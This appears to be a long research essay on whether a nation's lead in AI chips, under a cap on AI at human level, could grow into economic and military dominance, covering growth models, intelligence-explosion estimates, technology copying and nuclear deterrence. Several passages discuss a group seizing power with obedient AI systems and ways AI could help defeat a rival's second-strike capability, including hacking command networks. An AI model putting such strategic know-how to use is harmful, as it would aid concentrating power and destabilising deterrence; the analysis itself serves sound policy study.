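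The calculation favors the leader by assuming that its income lead matches its hardware lead. That holds only if human workers and physical bottlenecks hardly matter, which is unlikely in the first years. If the income lead were instead about the square root of the hardware lead, so that an 8 to 1 hardware lead brought a 2.8 to 1 income lead, the hardware lead would be down to 1.8 to 1 after ten years. Slow capital has a milder effect, leaving the hardware lead at about 2 to 1.

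The estimated rate of decay is more doubtful, and it may err in the follower's favour. Sytsma bases it on construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data centre. Those times show how soon a country can open a factory once it has the money, machines and skills, but not whether it will build more factories than a richer rival.

Unlike with chips, the model assumes that each side saves the same share of its income as ordinary capital and loses the same share of that capital to wear, so the capital gap moves towards the income gap but doesn't pass it. If chips behaved like that, μ and |λh| would be equal, and an 8 to 1 lead would last indefinitely. If the rate of decay, |λh|, were only 0.03 and μ were still 0.05, the lead would grow to nearly 13 to 1 in ten years.

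The lead fades in the RAND model because of an assumption that the follower adds hardware faster, relative to its income, than the leader does. That is plausible if China learns to make good chips in large quantities, but much less so otherwise. Rhodium Group's projections for 2030 also depend largely on whether China learns to do this.

### If AI workers improve other technology

A cap keeps AI from getting smarter, but AI workers could still invent better batteries, factory methods or ways of making chips. The technology gap and β therefore return to the model. If μ stays at 0.05, λh stays at −0.15 and the technology gap decays at 15% a year, the divergence condition requires β to be greater than 0.3.

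Starting from 8 to 1 in hardware and no technology gap, the same equations give these results:

| β | Income lead after 10 years | After 20 years | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.15 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 | Fades away |
| 0.1 | 4.9 to 1 | 2.7 to 1 | Fades away |
| 0.3 | 37 to 1 | 42 to 1 | Levels off at 42 to 1 |
| 0.5 | 480 to 1 | 7,800 to 1 | Grows without limit |

With β at 0.5, the log gap takes about 20 years to double once the technology and hardware gaps have settled into fixed proportions. Before then, the technology gap grows very fast from zero. The income lead passes 100 to 1 in less than five years, while the hardware lead shrinks to about 5 to 1.

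A lead of 7,800 to 1 is unrealistic because the equations are linear and their parameters never change. Those assumptions are reasonable for small gaps but not for enormous ones. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, a gap that would otherwise grow forever would end up very large but finite.

The result now depends on β, and the RAND study offers no evidence about its size. Sytsma says that feedbacks of this kind have no empirical precedent and draws β from between 0 and 1. To see what a given value would mean, suppose technological progress is proportional to the number of AI workers, which is generous to the leader. The leader's technology then improves eight times as fast as the follower's. For β to be 0.5 at the start, the follower's technology would have to improve by about 16% a year and the leader's more than triple each year. Even at the threshold of 0.3,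 the follower's would have to improve by about 9% a year and the leader's double each year.

Productivity in rich countries has usually grown by 1% or 2% a year. If the follower's productivity grew by 2% a year, β would be about 0.07, far too low for the lead to sustain itself. That would require the follower's own progress to be four or five times as fast. Millions of AI researchers might eventually achieve this, but probably not while they have to wait for laboratories and factories.

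The threshold also depends on how quickly technology spreads. With these hardware values, it is twice the rate at which the technology gap decays. If the gap decayed at only 3% a year, the threshold would fall to 0.06, and even ordinary progress would exceed it.

### Making AI workers cheaper

When chips are scarce, the RAND model keeps the ratio of one side's AI workers to the other's equal to the ratio of their hardware, so it leaves out gains from more efficient software. If a side used some of its AI workers to make its software more efficient, it could run more AI researchers, who could then look for further improvements. This *efficiency loop* needs neither smarter AI nor more chips.

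*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) describes almost exactly this case with a toy model. Each AI researcher writes one paper a month and never gets better at it. Papers only reduce the computing power needed to run each researcher. The first doubling of efficiency takes two papers, so a single researcher achieves it in two months, and the same hardware can then run two researchers.

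Whether progress speeds up or slows down depends on how much harder the second doubling is. If the second doubling takes six papers, two researchers need three months. If the third then takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the number of researchers keeps growing. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two researchers finish it in a month and a half. When each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, it takes three-quarters as long, and the toy model reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, though in reality some physical limit would stop it first.

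Eth and Davidson express the condition with a number, *r*, which is how many times software doubles when the total research ever done on it doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Past research gives rough estimates of *r*. Epoch AI's central estimates are 1.4 for image recognition (with a range from 0.8 to 2.4), 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for a class of logic problems. Eth and Davidson's best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4, but that includes gains in ability, which a cap would rule out. The image-recognition estimate is also based on the computing power needed to train a system, while a capped side mostly wants to reduce the computing power needed to run one.

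Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, make a separate estimate that counts only reductions in the compute needed to run AI. They start from the same 1.4 and lower it to about 1, because reducing training compute doesn't always reduce running compute by as much. They then raise it to between 1 and 2 to account for methods such as training a small model to imitate a large one. They therefore think *r* is fairly likely to be above 1 even without gains in ability.

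That conclusion looks too confident for a capped contest. In their main estimate, which includes ability, Davidson and Houlden cut *r* from 4 to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, then to 1.7 because researchers would no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware. The second cut reflects OpenAI's finding that efficiency at a fixed level of performance doubled every 16 months, compared with every 9 months in Epoch AI's data. A cap would also fix the level of performance. But the estimate for running costs includes neither cut. Applying both would lower it to between about 0.4 and 0.85, and the loop would slow down.

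The first cut may be unnecessary, since a cap on ability doesn't stop anyone from buying more chips for experiments. With only the second cut, the range is about 0.6 to 1.1. We therefore can't tell from this evidence whether an efficiency loop would accelerate, though slowing down seems somewhat more likely.

Later evidence supports acceleration more strongly, at least for AI without a cap. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, review work by Ho and Whitfill that puts *r* between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. If *r* stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half. But Chan and colleagues report that the productivity gains from automating AI research had not yet reached the level needed to start an intelligence explosion,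 although newer systems are probably approaching it.

### Experiments and the limits of the loop

AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Whitfill and Wu (2025) ask in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* how far research labour can replace this compute. If the two are complements, extra researchers on a fixed stock of chips soon run out of useful experiments. An intelligence explosion requires labour to be a good substitute for compute.

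The available data don't settle whether software alone could cause an explosion. Chan and colleagues say the data suggest it couldn't if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. It isn't clear that they do, because researchers can often predict how a large system will behave from much smaller ones. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute.

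A cap makes this obstacle smaller. If no one may train systems above human level, developers have no reason to keep building larger systems. Each gain in efficiency then reduces the computing power needed for an experiment on a human-level system, so researchers could run more experiments on the same chips.

Even so, acceleration might be gentle. Davidson and Houlden guess that replacing each human researcher with 30 AI researchers, each thinking 30 times as fast, would make software progress only about eight times as fast, despite providing 900 times as much labour. They also allow for researchers getting in one another's way. Under their median assumptions, including an *r* of 1.2, each doubling of software would initially take only about 3% less time than the one before. If *r* stayed at that level, software would have to double 20 times, a millionfold improvement, before the pace of progress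 doubled.

Running costs may not be able to fall very far. Davidson and Houlden estimate that software could improve by a factor of between a million and 10^16 after AI research is fully automated, but that estimate is for making AI more capable with the same training compute. They think there may be much less room to cut the compute needed for a fixed level of ability. Doing a skilled person's job must take some minimum amount of computing.

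That minimum affects the gap between the two sides because it is the same for both. A leader with eight times the compute would get there sooner, since it could run more AI researchers and more experiments. If research effort has the diminishing returns that Davidson and Houlden assume, eight times the resources would make progress about 3.5 times as fast from any given starting point, so the follower would need about seven years to match what the leader achieved in two.

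Suppose the leader steadily cuts the computing power needed to run an AI worker tenfold in those two years, and that no further savings are possible. By then the follower has cut its own requirement only about twofold. If the ratio of chips hasn't changed, the leader's advantage in AI workers, which began at 8 to 1, is now about 41 to 1. Over the next five years the follower finds the remaining savings, and the ratio returns to 8 to 1. This happens whether *r* is a little above 1 or a little below it, so the condition for acceleration matters less to the contest than one might expect from the debate about intelligence explosions.

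The leader could use the extra income in the meantime to buy more chips. In the capped equation, though, a fivefold efficiency lead adds only about 0.08 a year to the log hardware gap, less than half of what the export controls added in the earlier example. The more serious danger is what the leader could do with 41 times as many workers in the years before the follower catches up. The follower would catch up sooner if it could copy the savings instead of discovering them.

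## Allowing for trade, copying and theft

A follower that can copy the leader's discoveries doesn't have to spend seven years repeating two years of research. Copying also affects whether one country could grow rich enough to dominate the others without attacking them. Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could affect economic growth, examines this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He tentatively concludes that the leading country in AI probably could outgrow everyone else, but only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. His analysis leaves out the possibility that other countries would use force to prevent this.

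### Growth that speeds up with size

In recent history, countries have doubled their output about every 30 years. Two economies that grow at the same steady rate keep the same ratio for ever, so a large country doesn't pull away from a small one merely by being large. Davidson expects this to change once AI can do both mental and physical work, because the reinvestment loop could then expand a country's whole workforce. (Most economists, he notes, don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly.)

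He illustrates the idea with a simple equation:

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k × Y0 × t)

Here *Y0* is an economy's starting output, *t* is the time in years and *k* is a constant. The growth rate is *k* times current output, so when an economy's output doubles, its growth rate doubles too. Suppose the leader starts with an output of 30 and the follower with 20, and *k* is 0.001.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Leader's yearly growth rate | Follower's yearly growth rate |
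| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 1.5 to 1 | 3% | 2% |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 2.25 to 1 | 7.5% | 3.3% |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 6 to 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 51 to 1 | 300% | 5.9% |

Four months later the leader's output becomes infinite, so the equation must stop describing a real economy before then. Even in year 30, with the leader growing at 30% a year, the follower still has a seventh of their combined output. Davidson says output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with nearly everything. He thinks output could double in weeks at the limits of technology.

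The follower always stays 16.7 years behind the leader. It takes that long to grow from 20 to 30, and from then on it repeats the leader's path exactly. The ratio between them rises so steeply only because the leader grows by a larger and larger factor every 16.7 years.

### Trade, suppliers and precedent

Countries that trade freely grow more like one large economy than like several small ones. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If all other countries traded with each other but not with the United States, their bloc would start three times as large and would outgrow it. The leader therefore needs more than half of world output to be sure of winning.

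Davidson thinks AI could plausibly take the United States past half of world output. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give America about 70%. (America's share is already about a quarter, so it can't rise eightfold, but if the ratio of American to other output did, from 1:3 to 8:3, America would have 73%.) Britain never came close to half. The United States and its allies already produce more than half, so a bloc could start with a share that a single country would first have to reach.

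If AI is capped at human level, the United States would have to triple its output relative to the rest of the world's to produce half of world output. While physical work remains the bottleneck, even an optimistic 50% gain over the rest of the world would raise its share only from 25% to 33%. If capable robots later made output proportional to compute, the United States could exceed half much more easily, because about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in 2025.

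A slim majority may not be enough for dominance in practice. In the example above, the leader starts with 60% of the combined output and reaches 90% after 31 years, when its economy is doubling in about a year. A bloc that started with 51% and the same 3% annual growth would reach 90% only when its output was doubling in about a month. If nobody can build factories and power stations that fast, the bloc would stay ahead without ever becoming dominant.

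The leader would also have trouble doing without foreign suppliers. ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and America would have to rediscover much of what ASML knows before it could replace those machines. Davidson replies that a break in trade hurts everyone. If output fell to a third in every country, the leader would keep its share of the world total. It could threaten a break to get terms that preserved its lead, or reduce its dependence gradually. He also expects very fast growth to make up the loss quickly.

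This reply is weaker under a cap. The losses need not be equal, and the leader's AI workers depend on some of the imports that are hardest to replace. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its production while the others lost half of theirs, its share would fall to 50%. Growth would probably also be slower under a cap, so the leader could lose more from a few years without new chipmaking machines than it would gain from dominance.

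A trading bloc might also hesitate for fear of setting a precedent. Imagine 100 people with equal shares of the economy. If 51 of them band together and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the winners could later do the same to the other 25. People who foresee this might prefer that nobody start. Davidson suggests several ways around this problem and finds two most persuasive. A shared ideology such as democracy could hold a bloc together after its rivals were gone. If the winner is a single country, its government can stop half the economy from breaking away.

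### Copying as the main obstacle

Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. A country at the frontier has to discover new technology, while one behind it can buy, imitate or steal what already exists. Japan, South Korea and China all grew much faster than the United States this way for long periods of the twentieth century.

Countries have caught up unevenly, however. In the figures Davidson charts, South Korea had nearly reached the American level of output per person by 2022, but China had reached only a little over a third of it after more than four decades of catching up, and India about a seventh. A country can therefore be very good at copying and still remain poorer for a generation or two, which may be long enough for the richer side to use its advantage.

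AI software has spread much faster than industrial technology. Forethought gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose developers copied and improved on American training methods. When OpenAI announced its o1 model, it included a graph showing that the model did better when it used more computing power on each answer, and that alone made similar systems much easier to build. When a company sells access to a model, its rivals can train their own models on the answers. When robots and chips go on sale, competitors buy them and take them apart.

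A leading government that wanted to stop this would have an even bigger problem with its own companies. AI workers are most valuable where there are people, factories and raw materials for them to work with, and most of those are outside the United States. American companies would compete to sell AI labour to a German manufacturer, for instance, which would use it to build better robots in Germany. Those robots would then build the next generation there. To prevent this, Washington would have to forbid sales that made the United States richer, and risk losing the customers to Chinese companies.

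So to dominate the world by growth alone, a country would have to accept being poorer for a while and control its own businesses. Davidson can imagine two groups doing this. The United States and its allies might extend today's chip controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. Or a small group might seize power in the leading country and use obedient AI systems to run its government and economy. The coalition seems more likely, but its members would have to satisfy their own exporters, and several trade heavily with China.

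Even complete success might not last, because the leader would stop growing once it reached the limits of technology, and the others would catch up. Davidson argues that the leader could claim resources in space before then, since less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output that took 90% of the solar system would make its lead permanent. It is unclear whether a country with 60% of world output could take more than 60% of the solar system, especially if the others saw what was coming. A cap on AI doesn't rule out any of this, though it would probably delay it a great deal.

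### Who can copy whom under a cap

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario, thinks Davidson overstates the importance of copying. Engineers need months or years to reverse-engineer a foreign product. If AI invents new products 100 times faster, the old ones will be obsolete before human engineers have copied them. He also expects fewer secrets to leak once AI systems do the research. Hardly any people will know anything worth stealing, and spies won't be able to get jobs on research teams made up of AIs. A developer can also prevent its AIs from revealing secrets more easily than it can prevent leaks from an industry of people.

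Davidson answered that the follower would have AI as well. Copying starts from clues, such as the product itself, so he argued that AI should speed it up at least as much as it speeds up invention. He agreed that spying would decline but thought most technology spreads through sales and publications. Kokotajlo responded that the follower's AI would be worse. He roughly estimated that at the fastest stage of the AI 2027 scenario, a project six months behind does research about 100 times more slowly than the leader. Davidson accepted that a gap of that size could make copying too slow.

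Once both sides reach the human-level cap, the follower's AI engineers are as good as the leader's, but there are fewer of them. There may still be enough to keep up by copying. If copying an invention took a tenth of the work of making it, a follower with an eighth as many AI engineers as the leader could copy everything the leader invented and have a fifth of its engineers left over. If copying took half the work, it could copy only a quarter of the inventions.

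Kokotajlo's point about secrecy still partly applies. A leader with a capped model may have found ways to run its AI workers on much less computing power, and it could hide those methods even though it has no superior model to hide. Customers see only the answers, so the methods may be one of the easiest advantages to keep secret. In the example where better software temporarily raised an 8 to 1 lead in AI workers to 41 to 1, secrecy would determine how long the higher ratio lasted.

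Copying can't bring the ratio below 8 to 1 without more chips. A stolen file can run in thousands of places the next day, but a stolen chip design is of little use to a country without the machines, suppliers and experienced staff to manufacture it. The follower's AI workers could help develop these, and Davidson expects China to learn from TSMC's innovations, but building an industry still involves waiting for equipment and test results. A cap therefore makes chips a larger part of any lasting advantage.

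### Whether ordinary workers could make growth accelerate

The reinvestment loop doesn't require workers who are better than people. Davidson's version does require workers for physical jobs, so AI systems would need capable robots. But multiplying workers isn't enough to make growth accelerate. If a country doubles its AI workers, robots and machines, it doubles its output. It can then add twice as many the next year, which is the same percentage increase as before. Growth would be fast but steady, and if two countries grew this way at the same rate, the ratio between their outputs would stay the same.

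The growth rate rises only if research keeps making the workers and machines more productive. Human-level AI can do research, so growth could accelerate under a cap, but estimates of how much differ. In Davidson's equation, doubling output doubles the growth rate. Korinek and colleagues use a long-run value of 0.35% more ideas for each 1% more research. With that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by only about 27%, if research grows in step with output and better technology raises the return on investment.

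The leader pulls ahead much more slowly under the weaker version of Davidson's equation. If the economies again start at 30 and 20 and the leader initially grows at 3%, the original equation puts the leader ahead by about 8 to 1 after 31 years, while the weaker version gives 1.8 to 1. Under the weaker version, reaching 9 to 1 takes about 83 years, or about 21 if AI workers raise the initial growth rate to 12%. All of these figures assume no copying, so they are close to the best case for the leader.

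Human-level workers could produce the growth the argument depends on, but probably over decades and only after robots had become as useful as people. A follower would have a long time to copy, trade and build chip factories.

### Leads of a few months

If the whole world were changing very fast, a lead might not have to be decades long to matter. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, started from Paul Christiano's prediction that AI would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo put the chance of a single project getting far enough ahead to dominate at 30% or more, though many people thought such gradual progress ruled this out.

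He reasoned that at several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the entire world as it was 30 years earlier. If progress runs 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should give the same advantage as a 30-year lead would have then. Companies already have leads of that length quite often.

A project could keep such a lead without inventing more than the rest of the world, because it could use everyone else's published ideas and hide its own. The project with the most hidden ideas would be in front. Britain tried to stop its industrial technology from leaving the country, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the plans. A single project is easier to guard than a whole economy, though, and it would have to keep its secrets for only a few years. Even with help from spies, the Soviet Union took four years to match the American atomic bomb.

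Christiano objected that keeping technology secret loses money. Companies let others use their technology because they get paid for it, and they spend the money on developing more. A project that sold nothing would fall behind in compute. Kokotajlo replied that wealthy backers can support an unprofitable project for years, as Google's parent company had done with DeepMind. Another reader doubted that this would work in a booming economy, where a backer who earned nothing for three years would be poor compared with those who had invested in the boom. The same reader suggested that the project could sell its services without revealing how they worked, as Google does with its search engine. Christiano agreed, however, that a major *country* could pull ahead and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress sped up.

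Kokotajlo later admitted a different mistake, which none of the critics had spotted. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a project has 300 secret ideas and its rivals discover 100 a year, it is three years ahead. If AI then lets the rivals discover 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas give the project a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, it would need 3,000.

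Kokotajlo compared the contest to two identical cars speeding up on a slip road, one three seconds behind the other. The distance grows, but the second car stays three seconds behind. The economies of 30 and 20 behave in the same way, with a gap of 16.7 years. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research that everyone can use, the effect is like a strong wind pushing both cars forward. The distance still grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks sharply. He concluded that keeping a three-year lead through such a period would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the twentieth century. He still thought a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it began the period with 30% of the important research.

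Allowing for trade, copying and theft weakens the case that a company could gain lasting dominance more than it weakens the case for a country with most of the world's chips. If research depends on the number of AI workers, a country with three-quarters of the compute might produce at least half of the new ideas, even with diminishing returns, and its rivals would get much less help from ideas produced elsewhere. But to benefit, the country would have to hide discoveries made all over its economy, which Britain failed to do.

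A reader who replied to Kokotajlo in 2019 wrote, from memory, that a country with a better battleship design gained little from it, because every country with enough shipyards soon switched to the new type and the arms race began again. A large gap was more likely to come from a difference in the ability to build ships. This point fits a contest under an AI cap especially well, with chip factories and data centres in place of shipyards.

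### How quickly AI spreads now

Software has recently spread within months, while a large gap in hardware has remained. Epoch AI found that between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. AI Futures Project, which put America's compute at five times China's, expected Chinese models to be only three to six months behind. DeepSeek had barely 1% of the world's advanced AI compute at the time.

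How far behind a model appears depends heavily on the test. The US government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), judged in April that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier. On the tests DeepSeek chose to report, the gap was about two months. DeepSeek V4 scored 90% on a well-known set of science questions, where OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On a software task that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?* finds a similar pattern across 17 tests. Models whose weights anyone can download were four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones.

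Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private results are probably the better guide to how well an AI worker would do an unfamiliar job. The difference appeared again with Kimi K3, a Chinese model released in July 2026. *China just erased America's AI lead* (Axios, 2026) reported that the model had beaten the best American models at designing the visible parts of websites. A week later, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) described a joint British and American study in which Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on hacking tasks, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models.

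Chinese developers keep up partly through *distillation*, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), Chinese labs have created thousands of fraudulent accounts to harvest answers from American models. The paper argues that if Washington stopped this and closed the loopholes in its chip controls, it might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. Anthropic has a commercial interest in both measures because it competes with the Chinese labs, and the measures would make its rivals' products worse or more expensive. In July the company again urged tighter controls (Seth, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*, 2026).

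Other evidence supports parts of Anthropic's case. CAISI's tests show a gap, and Davidson independently names distillation as a way for technology to spread. But nobody has shown how much of China's progress depends on distillation, and Anthropic credits the Chinese labs with world-class talent. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, so its estimate of 12 to 24 months is best read as a hope. The estimate applies to models that keep improving. If AI were capped at human level, slower copying would delay the follower in reaching the same cap.

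Chinese labs have also given away a good deal of their own technology. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, says most of the leading labs publish the details of their models, which helps them improve on one another's work faster. At least 16 companies based outside China offer DeepSeek's latest model, according to Bresnick. From January 2026, the best downloadable models were on average only four months behind the best closed ones in Epoch AI's index. Anthropic reports that Chinese labs have begun to keep their strongest models to themselves, so this source of free technology may shrink.

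If the leader reached human level eight months before the follower, it would have the only human-level AI workers until the follower caught up. In eight months, an economy that doubled every year would grow by about 60%, and one that grew by 10% a year would grow by about 7%. The follower would then have equally good AI workers, but still only an eighth of the chips to run them on.

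## Judging whether an economic lead becomes military dominance

More AI workers can make a state stronger in war in three ways. The state can grow richer and buy more arms, develop better weapons sooner, or use AI workers in military jobs such as planning, intelligence and hacking. The slowest step in each process limits how quickly the state gains strength, and extra AI workers speed up some of these steps far more than others.

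### Three routes to armed force

For buying arms, the slowest step is production. In the first years, a compute lead of 8 to 1 might raise the leader's relative output by only a few per cent, and an economy that is 4% larger buys 4% more arms if it spends the same share on them. The follower can cancel that by raising its own share slightly. (The Soviet Union kept up with a much richer rival for decades by spending a far larger share.)

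Turning money into weapons also takes time. In 2024 *Situational Awareness* cited the interception of "99%" of the 300 missiles in an Iranian attack on Israel as a sign of what better technology can do. By October 2026 Ukraine was short of American Patriot interceptors because the US war with Iran had drained the stockpiles, according to ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026). The United States had the design and the money, but not enough finished missiles. AI workers could plan new production lines and find suppliers, but until there are capable robots, people and machines have to build the missiles, and China has more of both. The side with fewer chips could therefore lead in manufacturing capacity for years.

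Weapons research depends most on testing and fielding, which means getting a new weapon to trained units. Design can go very fast. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a paper from the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, describes an AI weather model that runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulations, and notes that such simulations underpin much modern weaponry. AI also found nearly 400,000 new stable compounds, which would have taken more than a century at the earlier rate. Both results came from specialised programs, so they show how much design can speed up but not what eight times as many AI workers would add.

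Somebody still has to make a promising compound, shape it into armour and test it by shooting at it. Even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade, according to the Los Alamos paper. The US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine, formally under construction since 2020, is due in 2031. AI workers can reduce the number of failed tests by picking better designs, but they can't shorten a two-year sea trial to two months.

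AI workers could take up military office work almost at once because it doesn't require factories. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told 80,000 Hours that the United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can process. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, cites reports that American forces used Anthropic's model Claude to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles during strikes on Iran.

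The slowest step here is training and integration. Commanders have to learn when to trust the results, and they have to change their procedures and rehearse the new ones. Extra AI workers can write the manuals and run the exercises, but officers still learn at human speed. Hackers also can't test a large attack on the real target without revealing it. More workers could build a more detailed replica of the rival's network for practice, but they couldn't be sure it was accurate.

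### The Gulf War comparison

Better weapons can matter enormously once an army has them. Situational Awareness gives the example of the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition had a technological lead of 20 to 30 years over Iraq. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, and the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. Attacking prepared positions normally takes three to five times the defender's numbers. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

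Technology wasn't the only cause, since the ground attack followed more than five weeks of bombing and the coalition's troops were much better trained. The coalition also stopped after driving Iraq out of Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. So the war is good evidence that a lead of two or three decades can win battles with few losses, but poor evidence about ruling a country afterwards.

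Aschenbrenner expected a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to bring an advantage of this size, because machines much smarter than people would fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. AI workers capped at human level would have to build the 20-year advantage through numbers alone. Suppose, for illustration, that research speed is proportional to the square root of the number of researchers. A leader with eight times as many researchers would then work about 2.8 times as fast (8^0.5). Nobody knows the exponent for weapons research. An exponent of 0.3 would give 1.9 times the speed, and 0.6 would give 3.5 times.

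If the follower makes one year of progress each year, the leader makes 2.8, so its lead grows by 1.8 years annually. The lead reaches 20 years after 11 years and 30 years after about 16. But the Gulf War lead was measured in years of progress at the late twentieth-century pace. If AI workers made even the follower's research five times as fast as that, the leader would gain about nine of those years every year and be 20 years ahead in a little over two.

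Testing and building change this a great deal. Suppose they took half of a weapon's development time at the old pace, and that AI workers can't shorten them. If research goes *s* times as fast as it used to, Amdahl's law, which also limits teams of agents, gives the speedup for development as a whole:

1 / (0.5 + 0.5 / s)

The speedup can't exceed 2. The table shows how long a leader with eight times as many researchers would need to get 20 years ahead.

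| Follower's research speed | If AI speeds up every step | If half the development time is fixed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old pace | 11 years | 42 years |
| Five times the old pace | 2.2 years | 99 years |

When half the time is fixed, faster research on both sides makes it harder for the leader to pull away, because both sides then spend most of their time waiting for tests and factories, and the leader waits as long as the follower. Even with the temporary 41 to 1 lead in AI workers that better software might bring, the leader would need 27 years to get 20 years ahead if the follower's research stayed at its old pace.

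Hacking tools and software for jamming or targeting are close to the case where AI speeds up every step. In that case, a leader with capped AI could plausibly gain the equivalent of 20 years within a few years. Submarines, aircraft and missiles are closer to the case where AI can't speed up part of the work, and ten years of effort would bring a lead of only two to five years. Better simulation might shrink that part, and robots might shrink it further. But a new weapon also has to reach the troops before it is useful, and the follower can use that time to copy it or find a counter.

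### Whether nuclear deterrence would hold

Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with against the coalition. A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can suffer a nuclear attack and still respond with a devastating nuclear attack. As long as two rivals both have this capability, a first strike by either would be suicidal.

It also limits what a stronger state can demand. Winter-Levy puts the American economy at about 15 times the size of Russia's and considers American conventional forces far superior. Yet the United States can't press Russia very hard on matters such as Russian territory or the survival of the Russian government, because Russia can threaten to escalate. If a compute lead of 8 to 1 eventually became an economic lead of the same size, it would still be smaller than the American lead over Russia, which hasn't given the United States control over Russia.

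Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official who took part in the same interview, described three ways to remove a rival's second strike. An attacker could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, cut the communications between its leaders and their forces, or build missile defences that stop whatever survives.

Destroying all the weapons requires near-certainty about each of them. Suppose the rival has ten missile submarines at sea, and the attacker has an independent 95% chance of finding and sinking each one. The chance of getting all ten is 0.95^10, or about 60%. To have a 99% chance overall, the attacker would need a 99.9% chance against each. Winter-Levy says that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so if a single submarine escaped, missile defences that stopped 95% of its warheads would let ten through. (The chances wouldn't really be independent. A method that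 finds one submarine will probably find others, but a countermeasure that hides one may then hide them all.)

Submarines are very hard to find because radar is of little use under water, only low-frequency sound travels far, and the ocean is large and noisy. Nuclear submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with each other. AI workers could combine data from thousands of sensors and notice faint traces that people would miss. But the defender could jam the sensors or play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

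Mobile missile launchers are easier for AI to find. Winter-Levy notes that China parades many of them through Beijing, so a model could learn to recognise them from the many images available, and AI could greatly reduce the area to search. But the follower can use netting, decoys and faster vehicles, none of which takes much compute, so it can protect its weapons without matching the leader's AI workforce.

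Winter-Levy and Lalwani think hacking may be the most plausible way to prevent retaliation, because an attacker might get into the communications of leaders whose bunkers lie 700 metres underground. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. But the attacker couldn't rehearse against the real network, so its president would have to risk the country's cities on an untested plan.

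Others think a big enough AI lead could overcome these obstacles. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that such a lead could undermine the near-certainty of retaliation, and that a successful first strike could start and end a great-power war within hours. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that autonomous weapons could quickly knock out command posts and that AI intelligence analysis could locate warheads and submarines. *Situational Awareness* goes further, predicting millions or billions of mouse-sized drones that would sabotage nuclear forces, and thousands of interceptors for every opposing missile.

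Aschenbrenner was writing about superintelligence, and the drones and interceptors he describes would also require enormous production. Winter-Levy points out that rivals would see a state filling the ocean with sensors or building huge missile defences, and would probably have time to respond. They might not notice if it began to learn far more from the images and signals it already collected, and capped AI workers would be well suited to that analysis. The most credible nuclear danger from a compute lead is therefore a period when the leader has located most of the rival's weapons and the rival doesn't yet realise it must hide them better.

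A state that fears this can prepare other ways to retaliate. The Los Alamos paper recommends a wide variety, so that no single discovery defeats them all, and says the United States has developed many options it never deployed. It also notes that this could start a destabilising arms race. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* raises a worse possibility, that weaker states losing ground might automate their launch decisions. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Automation would make a disarming attack harder, but it could also make an accidental nuclear war more likely.

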